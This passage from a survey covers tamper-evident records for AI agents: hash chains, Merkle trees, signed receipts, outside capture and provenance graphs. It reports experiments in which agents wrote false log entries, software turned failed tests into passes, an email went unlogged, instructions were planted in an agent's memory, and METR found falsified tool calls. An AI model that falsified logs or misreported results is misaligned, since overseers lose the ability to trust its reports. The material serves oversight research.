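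Failures with several causes get little attention, and benchmarks label them differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses the error. Who&When's labeling rule would assign the failure to the first agent, because its mistake came earliest, while TraceElephant's would assign it to the second, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against forcing a single answer and introduces a benchmark in which experts label failures from several perspectives.

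Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 50 runs from telecommunications work in which users had complained about a problem and one or more steps could be to blame. The method found at least one true cause in 47% of the runs, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes. Real incidents often have several causes too. The attack on Hugging Face involved agents willing to break in, a route to the internet through Artifactory, and a connector with far too many rights. A method that must name one agent and one step can't report all three.

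## Signed, chained and independently captured records

The experiments on finding failures assumed that the logs were genuine. In a dispute over a refund, the shop and the returns firm would each have a reason to change their own log and distrust the other's. Several technical proposals address this problem, and what each can prove depends largely on who writes the record and who keeps it.

| Method | Who writes the record | Who keeps it | What it proves |
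| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash-chained log | The firm whose work it describes | The same firm, while somebody else holds the latest hash | Nobody has changed the entries since the other party received that hash |
| Merkle-tree log | Any firm that submits entries | Ideally an independent log operator | A particular entry was in the log when the operator published its root |
| Signed receipts | The caller and the tool server | Each keeps the other's signature | The holders of two keys signed the same contents |
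| Gateway log | The gateway's operator | The gateway's operator or an archive | Which calls passed through the gateway |
| Operating-system capture | A program outside the agent's process | Ideally a store on another machine | What the process sent and received, and which programs and files it used |
| Provenance graph | Software that collects records from the agent and its tools | The system's operator | How the recorded items connect, but not whether they are genuine |

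### Hash-chained logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that have the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

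To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the account number in the new record, and keeps the last four digits. The starting hash, h(0), is 0. Suppose the returns firm's log contains four refunds, the second of which went to the wrong Dana Reyes.

| Entry | Account | Calculation | Hash | Hash if entry 2 says 4417 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
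| 1 | 4102 | 7 × 0 + 4102 | 4102 | 4102 |
| 2 | 4471 | 7 × 4102 + 4471 = 33185 | 3185 | 3131 |
| 3 | 4388 | 7 × 3185 + 4388 = 26683 | 6683 | 6305 |
| 4 | 4250 | 7 × 6683 + 4250 = 51031 | 1031 | 8385 |

If the firm changes 4471 to 4417 and leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates them gets 3131 where the log has 3185. But the firm can also replace the last three hashes. The altered log then passes every check and ends in 8385, and only somebody who already had a copy of the original final hash, 1031, can tell that it has changed. A copy of one hash is enough to detect changes to any entry before it, so the shop would need to store only the latest.

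*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it where nobody can edit it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such a copy, everyone still has to trust the log's operator.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives the whole chain of records to an independent custodian. The agent's operator signs each record, and the custodian checks that it correctly follows the last one, keeps it, and returns a receipt. Each hash also covers the time and the agent's identifier, so an outsider can check the order of events without reading the records' contents. Recording is slower, however, because the operator must sign each record before it can finish the next, even if the agent makes several calls at once.

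### Merkle-tree logs

To check one entry in a long chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from there to a trusted one. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies a and H(c, d). The auditor hashes the entry, calculates the root and compares it with the published one. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, uses this method.

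Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined both structures. Their software chains an agent's events, builds a tree for every 100 of them, and publishes a value derived from each tree's root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They edited a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The tree exposed all ten edits. The chain alone exposed nine and missed the edit to the last event, because each entry's hash was stored only in the entry after it.

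Another test involved an operator who kept two versions of a log and showed each to a different person. Each version was internally consistent, so neither the chain nor the tree revealed the deception. Comparing the versions with the published values exposed it every time.

A blockchain is most useful when the parties never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The shop and the returns firm have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service or a shared log in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these options may be cheaper and simpler. The value published on the blockchain also doesn't contain the events, so if the returns firm loses its log, the blockchain proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

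### Receipts signed by both sides

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the shop signs its request to issue refund `rf_29`, and the returns firm signs the same request together with the result, "paid, ref p-552". Each keeps the other's signature, so the shop can't later deny asking for the refund and the returns firm can't deny reporting that it paid. If either alters its copy, the other's signature no longer matches.

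*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven earlier receipt projects and finds that most leave the signing key with the agent's operator. Signet, a project for MCP, comes closest to the refund example because the tool server can sign its responses with its own key. Figuera's own protocol, Sello, has the service that receives the call sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a Merkle-tree log. *VCT* (2026) applies two-sided signing to chatbots, so the user's device and the server both sign the state of the conversation.

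A receipt's value as evidence depends on who signs it. In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the agent and whoever gave it the task both sign. That could help settle a dispute between the shop and a firm that runs its agent, but the returns firm doesn't have to sign anything. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), only the software that runs the agent signs. This catches a model that reports five search results when the tool returned three, but an operator who controls that software could sign a false receipt.

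Suppose the returns firm receives the signed request, pays, and never returns its own signature. The firm can then prove what the shop asked for, but the shop can't prove that the firm received the request. *Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (2007) defines a fair exchange as one that leaves both sides with their evidence or neither with anything valuable. A simple exchange of signatures isn't fair in this sense, because one side has to sign first and the other can then withhold its signature.

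The shop could still use its own transcript and the payment firm's ledger, but it couldn't tell a withheld receipt from a lost reply. A neutral intermediary could hold the request until the returns firm signs for it. That would prove the firm received the request, but the firm could still move the money and then refuse to sign for the result. The returns firm can protect itself more easily by refusing to act on unsigned requests.

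The operator of a public log can withhold receipts too. Figuera describes an operator who returns ten receipts when twenty exist. All ten pass every check, and the owner has no sign that the others are missing. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or having services publish to several logs.

Even a complete set of receipts has limits as evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proving that a key's holder signed from proving that a human understood and intended the action, and the second remains an open problem. The shop's signature on the wrong refund would still be valid. Two parties can also agree to sign a false record, and if one company controls both keys, the second signature adds no independent evidence.

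### Recording outside the agent

Chains and signatures protect only the entries that somebody wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that claims a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and contains three such emails. The mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account, one more than the log contains.

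Zhao proves that no reliable check can confirm such a claim from the agent's log alone. If the agent's operator could leave an unapproved email out of the log without changing any independent record, the surviving records would be consistent with the claim whether it was true or false. An auditor can disprove the claim with one unapproved email and a complete record of approvals, but needs evidence covering every email to confirm it. Even with the gateway's record, the auditor can't be sure who sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the agent's account.

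A gateway can't record calls that bypass it, or what happens inside the tool server or the model. If the shop runs the gateway, the record is independent of the agent but not of the shop. Remote attestation can give outsiders evidence of which software a machine was running. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines attestation with separate records from the user, the agent and each service.

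Operating-system capture works closer to the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) use eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's core. AgentLoupe attaches these programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, so it can copy prompts and responses as readable text. It also records the system calls a process makes to start programs, write files and open connections, and labels them so an investigator can match each prompt with the actions that followed.

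The agent can't simply omit an entry from this record, because it doesn't write the record. On a customer's machine, such a tool might have captured the hidden recipient that `postmark-mcp` added, since the package ran there. But it would capture nothing inside the returns firm's server, and it can miss traffic if the agent uses an encryption library that the tool isn't attached to. AgentLoupe also keeps at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record it captures. An attacker with full control of the machine could switch the recorder off.

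### Testing a log against a second record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what an outside record adds. They first gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own log and made it write false entries. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

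The researchers then kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the agent. It contained all traffic with the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A program checked for ledger entries missing from the log and log entries missing from the ledger. It found all 28 falsehoods.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three coding agents on a new model. The program found 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers had made to copies of the logs. In the 84 unaltered logs, it reported no invented entries and correctly reported missing entries in 15. In an earlier test on five log formats, the program found 109 of 115 alterations. But it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Adding more exceptions, some written after the researchers had seen those logs,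 reduced that number to one.

AI models did much worse without the ledger. Claude Sonnet 5, reading one log at a time, flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones as altered. Human readers, by majority verdict, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the coding agent SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the logs of 19 of its 28 runs on the new model, though each log looked complete.

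Recording model traffic isn't enough if the agent's software also falsifies what it sends to the model. Dai and colleagues built a version that changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The ledger therefore recorded the false results, but it also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

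That check works only if the tool runs on the machine being recorded. If the database firm's server falsely returned only account 4471, a ledger at the shop would record the false answer as received.

Whoever controls the ledger can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched exactly. An investigator could repeat that check only while the provider still had its copies.

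The results come from coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, run by one operator. They don't show how well the comparison would work for days of activity across several companies, or against the kind of falsified tool calls METR found in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph links each result to the data and actions that produced it. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend W3C PROV, a standard with three basic types: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). They add types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. With their relation names, part of the refund would look like this:

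```
payment p-552   wasGeneratedBy   issue_refund
issue_refund    used             rf_29
rf_29           wasGeneratedBy   open_refund
open_refund     wasInformedBy    model call 2
model call 2    used             prompt listing accounts 4417 and 4471
```

An investigator can follow the links backwards from the payment to the prompt, or forwards from a bad decision to everything it affected. Souza and colleagues capture the data by adding a marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around each model call. They demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPT-4o chooses the settings for each layer. The live connection from the printer's sensors was still under development. The evaluation doesn't measure the queries' accuracy or resource use.

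Li and colleagues propose Agent-BOM, a graph for security audits. They define it as B = (A, V, E, α), where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed links and α the security details attached to nodes and links. Some nodes represent lasting components, such as models, tools and long-term memory. Others represent stages of a run, such as goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions.

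An audit rule on this graph specifies a suspicious starting point, a search backwards for its source, a search forwards for its effects, and the conditions under which the path counts as a violation. For the refund, an auditor could start at `issue_refund`, trace the account back to the choice between two customers, follow the payment forwards, and check whether anybody had confirmed the choice.

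Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four constructed attacks in OpenClaw, software for running agents, and report that it reconstructed all four. In one attack, instructions planted in an agent's memory took effect in a later session. They assumed that the collection software recorded events faithfully and that nobody could tamper with the stored records. A graph built from a falsified transcript would contain the same false entries, so provenance graphs work best with chained or independently captured records.

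### Measured costs and actual use

The cryptography adds little overhead per event. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with the full system and 20.3 with a plain log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. They projected that publishing values for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, batches of 100 would leave up to 100 seconds of events without a published value.

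Creating a receipt in Figuera's protocol took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and 467 bytes, excluding submission to a public log. A service that handled 1,000 calls per second would use nearly half a processor core creating receipts. Outside capture needs more storage because it keeps the content. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, or 2.78 times in the form they actually stored.

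Few systems keep signed, chained or independently captured records. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, and one of those adds a checksum. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports that its authors' own product uses a hash-chained audit log for MCP tool servers in production. Figuera reported that no services had adopted Sello as of May 2026 and noted that services have little reason to sign evidence about themselves.

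*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a larger deployment, in which Anthropic signs Claude's blocks of reasoning. When a customer sends a block back, Anthropic's system can check that it came from Claude. Outsiders can't use the signature to verify the block themselves, so it would be of limited use in a dispute with Anthropic.

The proposals by Emirdag, xkumakichi, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless updated. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), which covers decisions to allow or refuse a tool call, is also an Internet-Draft. None is yet a standard that a customer could require in a contract.

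### Privacy and the danger of one large store

A gateway or operating-system recorder that captures everything will include passwords, access tokens and customers' messages. If the shop, the database firm and the returns firm all sent their full records to one custodian, a single break-in could expose the records of all three. The support tickets stolen in the Drift attack contained access tokens, and a central archive of agent traffic would probably contain many more.

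Most of the proposals therefore keep hashes in the log and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* erases old contents but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its check. Emirdag's records can omit a sensitive field and keep a hash of the original value. An investigator can use the hash to verify any surviving copy of the contents, but can't recover the contents from it.

Hashes don't always hide the data they were computed from. If a receipt contained a plain hash of a four-digit account number, anyone could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. Sello avoids this by encrypting the receipt body, although its public log still reveals which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token.

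Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But each key is derived from a master key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the master key could read every event in the batch. Destroying the keys makes the contents unreadable, though the researchers don't claim that this always satisfies data protection law.

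A cheaper arrangement would be for the shop and the returns firm to keep their own records and exchange only the latest hash of each log every hour. Neither would hold the other's customer data, and each could later check whether the other had changed an entry made before the last exchange. Either could still delete the contents of its own log, so their contract would also need a retention period.
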